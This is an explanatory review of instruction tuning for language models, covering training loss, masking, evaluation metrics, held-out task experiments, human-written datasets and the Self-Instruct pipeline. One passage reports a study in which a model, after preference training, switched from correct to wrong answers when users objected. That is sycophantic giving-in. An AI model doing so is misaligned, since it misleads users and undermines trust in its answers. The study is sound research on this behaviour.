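# Instruction tuning of language models: human-written and self-generated data, and the limits of what it teaches

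## What instruction tuning is and how it works

Instruction tuning further trains a pretrained language model on pairs of instructions and responses, so that the model does what a user asks instead of merely continuing the text. A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Pretraining adjusts the network's weights on a very large body of text until it predicts that text well. A model that has had only this training is called a base model. Instruction tuning then uses supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given target outputs. The target outputs are the responses in the pairs, which cover many tasks, such as translating, summarising, answering questions and writing code.

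The method took shape around 2021. *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of Nathan Lambert's online textbook *The RLHF Book*, traces it to two developments. Researchers had begun to recast all kinds of language tasks in a common text-in, text-out format, which let them pool the datasets. GPT-3 had also shown that one large model could handle many tasks, though not reliably, if the prompt contained a few examples. *Towards Alignment-Centric Paradigm* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists three sources of the training pairs: people write them, a stronger model supplies the responses, or the model generates its own training data, as in Self-Instruct.

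Researchers understand how to do instruction tuning better than they understand what it teaches. A tuned model may have learned to follow instructions in general, or it may have learned the formats and patterns of its training pairs. In the second case, it would do well on familiar instructions but less well on new, reworded or unusual ones. The two cases are hard to tell apart on everyday requests, partly because of the training objective.

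### What a base model does with a request

Given the question "What is the capital of France?", a base model may continue with the same question about Germany, and then Italy. This example comes from the RLHF Book, and Hanada (2026) describes the same behaviour in *Deep Learning for Physicists*. By the standard of pretraining, this is a reasonable continuation, because the web is full of quizzes and exercise sheets in which one question tends to follow another.

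In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) asked three base models for an original solution to the problems of Clara, a student with a part-time job and a heavy course load. Llama-3.1-8B continued with another question, about how Clara could decide what steps to take. Gemma-3-12B continued with marking instructions, including partial credit for good ideas. Qwen3-8B wrote the start of a sentence about enticing donors and stopped. Coding requests that ended with the symbols that close a block of code often got no text, probably because documents in the pretraining data often end at that point. The researchers had to remove the symbols to get any answer.

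Base models also repeat themselves, especially older ones. *The Turking Test* (2020) asked an untuned model for the nth word or the nth character of a sentence. Accuracy stayed below 2%, worse than always naming the most common word or character, and a large share of the outputs were senseless repetition. Recent base models rarely fail to stop. Cheng and colleagues cut every output off at 4,000 tokens, and their base models hit that limit in 0.05% to 4.3% of samples, depending on the model and the type of task. The tuned versions hit it in at most 0.12%.

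Instruction tuning can change a model's behavior quickly. In an exercise in the RLHF Book, the reader trains OLMo 2 1B, a base model with one billion weights, on a human-written dataset and prints its answers to the same prompts every 50 training steps. At step 0 the model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces garbled markers. After a few hundred steps it gives short answers and stops.

A few hundred training steps seem too few to teach a model much about the world, and the model evidently has much of the ability already. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) points out that a user can get an essay from a base model by opening with "This is a 1000 word essay on" instead of asking for one. The superficial alignment hypothesis, which generalises from such observations, is that pretraining supplies nearly all the knowledge and ability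 and later training mainly selects a style of response.

### One training step

Take an invented pair. The instruction is "What is the capital of France? Answer in one word." and the response is "Paris."

A program first writes each instruction and its response as a single string in the model's chat template, a fixed set of markers that show the model where the user's text ends and its own response begins. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a template that consists, in order, of a start-of-sequence marker, a marker that opens the user's turn, the instruction, a marker that opens the assistant's turn, the response, and an end marker. Other model families use different markers, and many templates have room at the top for a system message with standing directions from the developer. The names inside the markers seem to matter little. When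 Hewitt and colleagues replaced "user" and "assistant" with the letters A and B in one of their experiments, the result changed by less than two percentage points. Once the model is in use, the software fills in the same template up to the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the next token the model produces is the first token of its answer.

The model then reads the whole string and computes, at each position, a probability for the token that comes next. Pretraining would count every one of these predictions. Instruction tuning usually masks the instruction, i.e. it multiplies the loss on the instruction's tokens by zero and the loss on the response's tokens by one, which is how *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) writes the rule. What remains is

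$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where x is the instruction, y_t is the token at position t of the response, and y_{<t} stands for the response tokens before it. Masking does not hide the instruction. The model still reads x and conditions every prediction on it; it just gets no credit for being able to predict what a user would type. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reasons, that loss on the prompt wastes training signal and can lead the model to memorise prompts. In a conversation with several turns, developers either count all of the assistant's turns or only the last.

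Masking the prompt is conventional, but there is some evidence against it. In *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024) varied the weight on the prompt's tokens from zero (full masking) to one for models trained on short responses. Small weights, from 0.01 to 0.5, gave better results than zero on multiple-choice and short-answer tests, and weights near one did better on tests that called for long outputs. This is plausible, since a three-token response provides very little to learn from.

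The three tokens in the invented response are "Paris", the full stop and the end marker. Suppose that before training the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8. The full stop's probability is low because the model is more likely to continue the sentence ("Paris, which lies on the Seine"). With natural logarithms, the three losses are 0.69, 1.61 and 0.22, and their mean is about 0.84. If training raises the probabilities to 0.9, 0.7 and 0.95, the losses fall to 0.11, 0.36 and 0.05, with a mean of about 0.17. Han and colleagues average the same way over a whole dataset, dividing by the total number of response tokens, so a response of 500 tokens counts a hundred times as much as a response of five.

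The last part of the step is the update, in which the training program works out how the loss would change with each weight and moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. The procedure is the same as in pretraining, but with a lower learning rate, which sets the size of these moves. According to the RLHF Book, OLMo 2 had a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in supervised fine-tuning, a thirtieth as large. Lowering the loss from 0.84 to 0.17 would take many steps over many pairs.

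### What the loss rewards

The loss falls when the model gives more probability to each token of the reference text. A good answer that is worded differently does not lower it. Suppose the reference answer is "Paris". If the model puts weight on "The" as the first token, as the start of "The capital is Paris", the loss is as high as if it had put that weight on "Lyon".

More important for the question of what tuning teaches, the loss takes no account of why the reference became likely. For a whole response y one can split its log-probability in two:

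$$\log p(y \mid x) = \log p(y) + \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y)}$$

Here p(y) is the model's probability for the response, averaged over many different instructions. The first term grows when the kind of response in the dataset becomes more likely in general. The second grows when this response becomes more likely under this instruction than under others. Training lowers the loss by increasing whichever term is easier to increase, and the total loss doesn't show how much each term contributed. In the invented example, about 70% of the improvement comes from the full stop and the end marker. A model could get that 70% by learning that responses in this dataset are short and end early, without using the question at all.

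The model could not get "Paris" that way. When two pairs differ in a way that only the instruction predicts, the loss pushes the model to use the instruction, and a dataset with many tasks has many such pairs. But the model may be using only a cue in the instruction. The word "France" is enough to make "Paris" likely, and the request for one word may have had no effect.

Hewitt and colleagues tested how much a model can learn from responses alone. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with an empty string in place of each instruction. A language model acting as judge preferred this model's answers to those of a normally tuned one about 43% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. The base model's win rate was 2.4%. The response-tuned model does answer the instructions it is given, and it must have learned to connect instructions with responses in pretraining, since the fine-tuning data contained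 no instructions.

### The stages before and after

Most models that people use receive further training after pretraining and instruction tuning. *WildTrace* (2026) describes today's typical recipe as supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, then reinforcement learning. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) says that the first stage teaches form, the second taste and the third judgment.

Preference training uses judgments about which of two responses is better. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate reward model on these judgments and then train the language model to score well with it. OpenAI used instruction tuning and then RLHF to train InstructGPT in 2022. Direct preference optimization (DPO), now common, skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

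Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned judge with a program that checks whether an output is correct. Hanada derives the simplest form of the update and notes that it uses the same gradient of log p(y | x) as supervised training, except that y is the model's own output and the gradient is weighted by that output's reward. The update uses no reference text, and a correct answer in unexpected words gets the same reward as any other, provided that the checker recognises it.

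This last stage can also train instruction following directly. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) adapts an open recipe named Tülu 3 and takes its RLVR prompts from two collections of mathematics problems and a set of instructions with constraints that a short program can verify, such as a word count. A model trained this way may keep to a word limit because it was rewarded for doing so during RLVR, whatever its instruction tuning contributed.

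One therefore cannot credit a released model's behaviour to instruction tuning alone. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested the open model OLMo-3-7B after each stage of its training. They took 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly, objected to the answer in eleven different wordings, and counted how often the model switched to a wrong one. It switched 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO, and the rate stayed about there through RLVR. The preference data contained no explicit examples of a model giving in to an objection. When the researchers trained on the part of the data that paired a stronger model's responses with a weaker model's, but reversed the preferences, the rate dropped to 0.6%. The effect of DPO also varies between models, so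 one cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. In the official versions of Tülu-3-8B, the rate fell slightly from supervised fine-tuning to DPO.

Many authors call any model that has been through the whole training sequence "instruction-tuned", which makes it harder to attribute effects to a single stage. The tutorial *Advancing Language Models through Instruction Tuning* (Zhang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) counts preference optimization and reinforcement learning as parts of instruction tuning. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) compares three "instruction-tuned" models with their base models: a Llama model trained with RLHF, a Qwen model whose training included DPO, and Mistral-7B-v0.3, which by its public description had supervised fine-tuning and no RLHF. All three were worse than their base models at producing random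 outputs in requested proportions. Mistral's decline suggests that supervised training is enough to cause the problem. The sizes of the three declines are weak evidence about what each stage contributes, because the models differ in many other ways. Comparing one model just before and just after its supervised stage would give cleaner evidence, as would training copies of one base model on different instruction-response pairs.

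### Four meanings of "unseen"

Papers on instruction tuning often report that a model generalises to unseen instructions, but "unseen" can mean at least four things. Suppose the training pairs include film reviews, each with an instruction to classify the review as positive or negative.

The instruction "Did the writer enjoy this film? Say positive or negative." only rephrases a task that was in training. An instruction to classify the review and justify the verdict in exactly nine words adds a new constraint. An instruction to call favourable reviews negative and unfavourable ones positive contradicts a habit the model learned in training. An instruction to translate the review into French is a new task if no training pair asked for a translation. Hanada describes the usual test for new tasks, in which researchers remove one type of task from the training data, tune the model on the rest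 and then try it on the missing type, called the held-out task.

These changes to the instruction test different things. A model that ignored instructions and always named the sentiment of a film review would score perfectly on the new phrasing. With the nine-word justification, it would get only the verdict right, and with the labels reversed, it would get every review wrong. Good results on reworded instructions are therefore weak evidence that a model follows them. Reversing the labels is a better test because following the instruction and answering from habit lead to opposite answers.

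This imaginary model would also fail the held-out task, but success on such a task is harder to interpret because a model may have learned the task at another stage of training. Hewitt and colleagues tuned a model only on poems and then asked it for recipes, which were new to the fine-tuning but very familiar from pretraining. They add that developers increasingly mix instruction data into pretraining, which is why one of their two base models was an early OLMo whose developers had not deliberately included any. Similarly, a model that has been through RLVR may already have been trained on a constraint that is absent from the supervised data.

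A tuned model's habits can show even when no instruction conflicts with them. When Cheng and colleagues gave tuned models an unfinished sentence to complete, the models sometimes commented on the scene, offered to elaborate or asked what the user wanted. Whereas the base models had continued a request as if it were ordinary text, the tuned models treated ordinary text as a request, because the chat template had put it where a user's message belongs.

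### Exact match and ROUGE-L

Much of the research on these questions scores a model by comparing its output with a reference answer. Exact match, which usually ignores capitalization and punctuation, gives an output 1 if it is identical to the reference and 0 otherwise. The model's score is the average over all test items. Exact match suits tasks with one short answer, such as classification.

ROUGE-L allows partial credit and is common for longer outputs. It is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in both the output and the reference in the same order, with gaps allowed. Precision P is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the output, recall R is its length divided by the length of the reference, and the usual score is 2PR/(P + R).

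If the reference answer is "The capital of France is Paris", the output "Paris is the capital of France" scores 0.67 on ROUGE-L, because it shares four words in order with the reference and each text has six. "The capital of France is Lyon" shares five and scores 0.83, while "Paris" alone scores 0.29. The false answer therefore scores higher than both true ones, and exact match gives all three a zero. Both metrics, like the training loss, measure closeness to a particular text. This is one reason later studies turned to judges that compare two answers, as Hewitt and colleagues did, or to constraints that a program can check.

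Format also strongly affects the metrics. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of France?", the reference answer is "Paris", and a base model writes "Paris. What is the capital of Germany?" This output scores 0 on exact match and 0.25 on ROUGE-L. If tuning teaches the model to stop after the first word, both scores rise to 1, even though the base model's output already contained the correct answer.

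## Instructions written by people, and tests on held-out tasks

The first large collections of instruction-response pairs were built from existing datasets. Researchers had been labelling text for particular language tasks for decades, and one good instruction can turn a labelled dataset into thousands of pairs. The alternative is to have people write the responses as well, to real or invented requests. Each pair then takes much more work, but the requests can be about anything.

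Most early evidence that tuned models can follow new instructions comes from labelled datasets, because these are already sorted by task, which makes it easy to leave one task out of training. The models in these experiments, from 2021 and 2022, are long obsolete, but researchers still test models this way.

### Adding instructions to labelled datasets

Researchers who pay crowdworkers to build a dataset give them written guidelines on what to do, what to avoid and what a good answer looks like. For *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions* (2021), Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues obtained the guidelines for nine datasets, split them into steps and rewrote each step in a common layout. The result, Natural Instructions, has 61 tasks and 193,000 examples. Each task took 5 to 34 hours to prepare. To check the instructions, independent annotators used them to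 answer 240 items and got more than 96% right.

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) wrote ten instruction templates for each of 62 public datasets, with gaps for the text of each example. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for instance by asking for a film review instead of asking whether a review was positive. The researchers named the tuned model FLAN.

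For *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) put out an open call for prompt templates. Using a shared tool, PromptSource, 36 contributors from 24 institutions wrote 2,073 templates for 177 datasets. Each template had to be grammatical and clear to a fluent English speaker who had never seen the task. Beyond that, the organisers encouraged variety. In one template, for example, an administrator of the website Quora asks whether two posts are similar enough to merge. The team trained the model T0 on part of this collection.

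One of their templates is for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Here is an invented row from such a dataset:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Premise | The bakery was closed all day on Sunday. |
| Hypothesis | Customers bought bread at the bakery on Sunday morning. |
| Label | 2 (contradiction) |

The template is "If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?", and a list translates the labels 0, 1 and 2 into "yes", "maybe" and "no". A program inserts the premise and hypothesis to produce the instruction: If "The bakery was closed all day on Sunday." is true, is it also true that "Customers bought bread at the bakery on Sunday morning."? The response is "no". A reversed template could ask for a sentence that contradicts the premise, with the hypothesis as the response.

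The largest of these collections was *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022), with 1,616 tasks of 76 types in 55 languages. It came from 88 contributors, some of them students doing a class project. Every submission was automatically checked for missing fields, duplicates and unbalanced labels. One or two other contributors then reviewed it, usually over four to six rounds. Finally, crowdworkers checked only the English tasks for unclear wording, because good crowdworkers in other languages were hard to find.

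The collections differ a lot in style. Wang and colleagues found that the average task description has 8 words in FLAN, 25 in PromptSource, 57 in Super-NaturalInstructions and 134 in the original Natural Instructions.

### Having people write the responses

For the supervised stage of InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI. The contractors wrote responses for a training set of about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI answered their questions in a shared chat room. They also wrote the first prompts, because few people sent instructions to the original GPT-3. Many of the later prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of InstructGPT. The contractors tried to infer what each user wanted and skipped requests that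 were too unclear.

The loss on a held-out set of these demonstrations only loosely tracked the quality of the model's answers. It stopped improving after one pass through the training data, but human ratings kept rising with further training, and OpenAI chose to train for 16 passes.

OpenAI kept its demonstrations private. In April 2023 the software company Databricks released an open set of about 15,000 prompt-response pairs for a model called Dolly 2.0. Willison notes in *Free Dolly* that other recent instruction-tuned models had used training data derived from GPT-3, whereas Databricks recruited about 5,000 employees to write its data. According to the dataset's description on DagsHub, they wrote both prompts and responses in eight categories, seven of them taken from the InstructGPT paper, and could use no web source except Wikipedia. TensorFlow's *databricks_dolly* page lists 15,014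 pairs and a licence that allows commercial use.

Databricks' chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, told Tech Brew that the employees who wrote its training data were spread over 40 countries but were mostly men at a technology company, with "very few doctors, very few musicians" (*Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data*, 2023). OpenAssistant, another open project from 2023, relied on more than 13,000 volunteers, who wrote and rated messages in 35 languages, playing both the user and the assistant.

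### Training without one cluster of tasks

To test FLAN on held-out tasks, Wei and colleagues sorted their 62 datasets into 12 clusters by type of task. For natural language inference, they removed every dataset in that cluster, tuned the base model on the rest, and gave the tuned model inference questions with an instruction but no worked examples. For translation, they tuned the base model again without the translation cluster, so each cluster they tested had its own version of FLAN.

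Holding out the whole cluster of inference datasets is stricter than holding out one dataset, which would leave the others in training. When Wei and colleagues tested inference, they also removed the paraphrase cluster from training, because deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing is close to deciding whether one follows from the other.

FLAN's base model had 137 billion parameters (weights), and each tuning run took about 60 hours on 128 cores of Google's TPU chips. FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither had examples in its prompt, although the researchers did use labelled examples to choose the best template for each dataset. FLAN beat its own base model on 21 of the 25, according to Google Research's *Introducing FLAN*.

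The sizes of the gains are more informative than the count. The table gives some of Wei and colleagues' results for the base model without examples, the base model with 3 to 10 worked examples in its prompt, and FLAN without examples, averaged over templates.

| Held-out task (metric) | Base, no examples | Base, with examples | FLAN, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to French (BLEU, a score of overlap with reference translations) | 11.2 | 31.5 | 32.9 |
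| Trivia questions (exact match) | 18.4 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
| Writing a sentence from given words (ROUGE-L) | 3.2 | 48.5 | 48.4 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (accuracy) | 51.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| Adversarial language inference, first round (accuracy) | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 |

In the first four rows, a few examples in the prompt helped the base model almost exactly as much as tuning did. Examples in a prompt change no weights, so the base model could already translate and answer trivia questions. It lacked a clear indication of what to produce, and after tuning on other tasks, the instruction was apparently enough. In the last row, tuning helped but examples did not. These comparisons call for some caution because the base model's prompts had been written for GPT-3 and nobody had adapted them.

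Tuning helped little where the instruction was redundant. On seven tests of common sense and pronoun reference, most of which amount to finishing a sentence, FLAN beat its base model on only three. Sanh and colleagues found something similar with T0. Its median accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely ending, rose from 34% to 58% when they removed the instructions from the prompts.

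Sanh and colleagues trained T0 from T5, an encoder-decoder model with 11 billion parameters, and held out four types of task: language inference, pronoun reference, sentence completion and choosing between senses of a word. They reported the median score over all prompt templates rather than the score for the best one. T0 beat the untuned T5 on all 11 held-out datasets and matched or beat GPT-3, which is 16 times as large, on 9 of them.

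Wang and colleagues held out 12 categories of Super-NaturalInstructions, containing 119 English tasks, for testing. They also excluded any training task that came from the same source dataset as a test task. That left 757 English tasks for training. Their model, Tk-Instruct, also started from T5. Every model in the comparison got the task's definition and two worked examples.

| System | ROUGE-L on the 119 tasks |
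|---|---|
| Copying the answer from a worked example | 28.5 |
| T5, untuned (11 billion parameters) | 30.2 |
| T0 (11 billion) | 32.3 |
| GPT-3, untuned (175 billion) | 45.0 |
| InstructGPT (175 billion) | 52.1 |
| Tk-Instruct (11 billion) | 62.0 |
| T5 trained on the test tasks themselves (11 billion) | 74.3 |

The program in the first row ignores the question and still scores 28.5, so the untuned T5's 30.2 shows almost no ability to do the tasks. Tk-Instruct's lead does not seem to be an artefact of the metric, because crowdworkers rated its answers at least as good as the reference answers 77% of the time and ranked the systems they judged in nearly the same order as ROUGE-L did.

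### Tasks, examples and model size

Adding tasks helped in all of these studies. FLAN's scores on three held-out clusters kept rising as Wei and colleagues increased the number of training clusters from one to seven, although the sentiment cluster added almost nothing. Using four datasets per cluster instead of one raised the average by almost 10%. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, Tk-Instruct's score rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of training tasks, up to 757 tasks.

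The number of examples per task mattered much less. In the same experiments, which used a T5 model with 3 billion parameters, performance on unseen tasks stopped improving at 64 examples per task. This makes sense if training helps by teaching the model how instructions relate to answers, since the thousandth example of one task teaches it little about other tasks.

Wang and colleagues found that T5 models did better with each increase in size, and that training on more tasks could partly make up for a smaller model. T5-Large, with about 0.8 billion parameters, scored 48.0 after training on 757 tasks, close to the 48.4 that the 3-billion-parameter model scored after training on 128 tasks.

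Evidence is mixed on whether using more prompt templates per dataset helps. Increasing the number from one to ten barely changed FLAN's performance on held-out tasks. When Sanh and colleagues increased it from one to an average of 5.7, median performance rose on 8 of 11 datasets. They suspect the results differ because their templates were more varied than FLAN's.

More training tasks do not always produce a better model, though. In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) trained the same 3-billion-parameter T5 on different collections and tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. With no examples in the prompt, the version trained on Super-NaturalInstructions scored 35.6%, compared with 41.4% for the original FLAN data, which has only 62 tasks, and 46.1% for the PromptSource collection. Their mixture of more than 1,800 tasks from all of these sources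 reached 50.3%. When they removed the turned-around tasks from it, the MMLU score fell to 41.7%, but the average on tasks included in training did not change. Variety in the training tasks seems to matter more for new tasks than for those the model was trained on.

### Small models

One of FLAN's results seemed to show that instruction tuning helps only very large models. Wei and colleagues repeated the experiment at five model sizes and found that tuning improved performance on held-out tasks at 68 and 137 billion parameters but worsened it at 8 billion and below. They suggested that learning the roughly 40 training tasks might use up a small model's capacity, whereas a large model has room left to learn how to follow instructions.

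Later results are strong evidence against a general threshold at that size. Sanh and colleagues tuned a T5 with 3 billion parameters on 39 datasets, almost the same number, and its performance on held-out tasks improved. As possible reasons, they point to T5's different architecture, its pretraining, in which the model fills in missing pieces of text, and again their more varied templates. Longpre and colleagues then trained T5 models of five sizes on between 8 and more than 1,800 tasks. Only the smallest, with under 100 million parameters, did best on held-out tasks when trained on less than the full set. If 40 tasks could use up the capacity of a model with 8 billion parameters, 1,800 should have far exceeded the capacity of T5-Base, which has about 250 million, but T5-Base was still improving at the full set.

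Scores on tasks that were in training peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined, less steeply in larger models. So capacity may limit how well a model does many known tasks at once, but it does not explain FLAN's losses on new ones. Nobody in these studies tuned FLAN's small models on the better data, which would have separated the effect of the data from that of the architecture.

Developers now routinely instruction-tune small models, such as the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 mentioned earlier. *CLASS-IT* (2025) tuned even smaller models, pretrained on roughly as much language as a child encounters. Instruction tuning helped somewhat when the models were then trained further on a specific task, but the benefit was less clear without that training. The tests without further training mostly covered grammar and factual knowledge, so they are weak evidence of how well the models follow instructions.

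### What training and test tasks still share

Wang and colleagues concluded from their results that models "do learn to follow instructions". Sanh and colleagues had similar results but wrote that they remained agnostic about why prompts help. The agnostic position is easier to defend, because a held-out task can have a lot in common with the training tasks.

A tuned model does much better on a held-out task when its training data includes similar tasks. Mishra and colleagues tuned BART, a model with only 140 million parameters, and first held out two randomly chosen tasks from each category. On the two question-writing tasks, BART scored 46 on ROUGE-L. When they held out every question-writing task instead, it scored 17. The two test sets were not identical, but GPT-3, which they did not tune, scored 33 on both, so the second was probably no harder. Instructions still helped in the stricter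 test, where a model tuned without them scored 6.

Answer formats also carry over to held-out tasks. FLAN's classification tasks put the word OPTIONS and a list of the permitted answers after the question, in both training and testing, so a model that had never seen an inference question had still practiced choosing from such a list. This matters less for FLAN and T0 than it might, because the researchers scored classification by comparing the probabilities of the permitted answers, and even an untuned model could not lose points for answering in the wrong format. It matters more when the model has to write the answer itself. Mishra and colleagues' BART scored 7 on held-out classification tasks when it got a one-sentence command and 50 when it also got the definition, presumably in part because definitions tend to name the labels. *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (2023) later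 applied a baseline that picks a permitted label at random, which shows how much of such a score a model could get by guessing.

The same people also tend to write both the training and the test instructions, so the two share a style. T0 did very well on held-out tasks with PromptSource templates, but on Super-NaturalInstructions it scored only two points more than the untuned T5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the style of their instructions was too different from those T0 was trained on. Longpre and colleagues cite a finding that training on Super-NaturalInstructions brings limited gains on other held-out benchmarks. The researchers who reported it blamed the collection's unusual format, and the low MMLU score that Longpre and colleagues got with the collection is consistent with the finding.

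Wang and colleagues ran a more controlled test of this by varying only how they presented each task. A model tuned on definitions scored 45.0 on new tasks with definitions. A model tuned on pairs of worked examples scored 49.3 on new tasks with examples, but only 22.4 with definitions. Even a model tuned only on short dataset names did better with definitions, scoring 33.3. Training on both definitions and examples mostly solved the problem. These results are hard to reconcile with a general ability to work out a task from whatever description is available, at least in a 3-billion-parameter model from 2022.

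The best evidence on the other side comes from prompts written by outsiders. Sanh and colleagues tested T0 and two versions trained on more data on 14 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of unusual problems whose maintainers supplied the prompts. At least one of the three models beat every untuned baseline on 13 of the tasks. The prompts were not in T0's own style, although each task had only one.

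Requests from real users were a harder test. Ouyang and colleagues tuned one copy of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN and another on about a million from T0. When contractors compared each version with the model tuned on OpenAI's 13,000 or so demonstrations, they preferred the FLAN version 30% of the time and the T0 version 27%. Both versions were better than plain GPT-3, but no better than GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt. The comparison favours the model tuned on demonstrations, because the test requests came from the same source as its training prompts. Still, a million examples from dozens of tasks had not prepared the model for what customers asked. Ouyang and colleagues note that classification and question answering, which dominate the research datasets, made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made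 up about 57%.

They also tested InstructGPT on requests that were rare in its fine-tuning data, which was more than 96% English. It could answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages, which they took as a sign that it had generalised the notion of following instructions. But GPT-3 could do the same with more careful prompting, and InstructGPT had also been trained with reinforcement learning, so these tests cannot show how much the written demonstrations contributed.

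## Instructions generated by the model itself

To avoid the cost of human-written pairs, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had the base model generate its own in *Self-Instruct*. They prompted GPT-3 with human-written tasks, collected the new tasks it produced, filtered them with simple rules and fine-tuned GPT-3 on those that passed. Generating the data cost about $600, and fine-tuning cost $338.

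### The Self-Instruct pipeline

The researchers and their labmates first wrote an initial pool of 175 seed tasks, each with an instruction and one worked example. The pipeline then repeats four steps, illustrated below with an invented instruction, "Tell me whether the following review mentions the price."

To get new instructions, a program draws eight existing ones from the pool, six written by people and two generated earlier by the model. It puts them in a prompt as a numbered list under the line "Come up with a series of tasks" and ends the prompt with "Task 9:". The most likely continuation of a list of tasks is another task, so the method works even on a model that cannot yet follow requests. The program stops the model when the numbering reaches 16, which gives up to seven new instructions per prompt.

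Next, the model identifies whether the instruction describes a classification task, meaning one with a small set of possible answers. The prompt shows 31 seed instructions, each with its correct label (12 yes, 19 no), and ends with the new instruction. The model should output yes for the invented instruction.

The third step produces the examples. For most tasks, the model writes an input and then the output, imitating complete examples of other tasks. Some tasks, such as writing an essay on school safety, need no separate input. Wang and colleagues found that writing the input first works badly for classification because most of the inputs fall under one label. When asked for examples of detecting grammatical errors, GPT-3 usually wrote sentences that had none. A model trained on such pairs could lower its loss by always giving the common answer. For these tasks, GPT-3 therefore writes the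 possible answers first and then an input to fit each. With the invented instruction, it might write "Yes" and "Lovely soup, but £14 a bowl is absurd", then "No" and "The waiter forgot our drinks twice".

Finally, the program filters the results. It keeps an instruction only if its ROUGE-L overlap with every instruction already in the pool is below 0.7. If two instructions have m and n words and share ℓ words in the same order, the score simplifies to

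$$\frac{2\ell}{m+n}$$

The invented instruction has nine words. Here is its overlap with three others, also invented:

| Other instruction | Words | Shared in order | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell me whether the following review is positive or negative. | 10 | 6 | 12/19 = 0.63 |
| Tell me whether the following review mentions the service. | 9 | 8 | 16/18 = 0.89 |
| Does this review say anything about how much things cost? | 10 | 1 | 2/19 = 0.11 |

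If the pool contains only the first of these, the filter accepts the new instruction. It then rejects the one about service, even though that is a different task, but accepts the one about cost, which is the same task in other words. The rule thus guarantees varied wording but only indirectly encourages varied tasks.

Other rules remove outputs that repeat the input and instructions that contain words such as "image" or "graph", since GPT-3 could not process pictures. If one input appears with two different outputs, the program discards both examples. Surviving instructions join the pool and can appear in later prompts. For fine-tuning, the program joins each instruction and its input in one of several layouts, some with headings such as "Task:", and GPT-3 learns to produce the output.

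### Yield and errors

The pipeline produced 52,445 instructions, 11,584 of them for classification, and 82,439 instances (inputs with their outputs). That is about 1.6 instances per instruction, far fewer than in the labelled datasets. Outputs averaged 19 words.

One of the researchers checked 200 random instructions with one instance each:

| Question | Yes |
|---|---|
| Does the instruction describe a valid task? | 92% |
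| Is the input appropriate? | 79% |
| Is the output correct and acceptable? | 58% |
| Are all three valid? | 54% |

With a sample of this size, the last figure could be off by about seven percentage points in either direction. Some of the errors are strange. One instruction is "The house on fire! go!", and the response to "What is your salary?" is a fragment of Python code. Another instruction asks which of several job candidates has the highest salary, but its input is a meaningless list of numbers for each candidate, and its output is "Highest salary".

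### GPT-3 before and after

The first test used the 119 held-out tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection that Wang had also led. Each prompt contained the task's definition and no worked examples. GPT-3 scored 6.8 on ROUGE-L before Self-Instruct training and 39.9 after. InstructGPT-001, an early version that OpenAI had trained on human demonstrations, scored 40.8. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on a sample of T0's human-written data gave a slightly lower score than Self-Instruct.

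The gain of 33 points greatly overstates what GPT-3 learned about the tasks. Untuned GPT-3 scored far below the much smaller untuned T5, which scored 25.7. GPT-3 usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop, which greatly lowered its ROUGE-L score. With two worked examples in its prompt, untuned GPT-3 scored 45.0 on the same tasks, more than the tuned model scored without examples, so like FLAN's base model, it could already do much of what the test required.

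For a second test, the researchers wrote 252 new instructions for practical uses such as email, social media and programming. Two of them rated the answers without knowing which model had written each. When answers with minor errors were counted as acceptable, the tuned GPT-3 was 5% behind InstructGPT-001. Later versions of InstructGPT did better than both. The raters agreed well on which answers were acceptable (Cohen's kappa was 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They gave lower ratings to answers that ran on, which also score lower on ROUGE-L.

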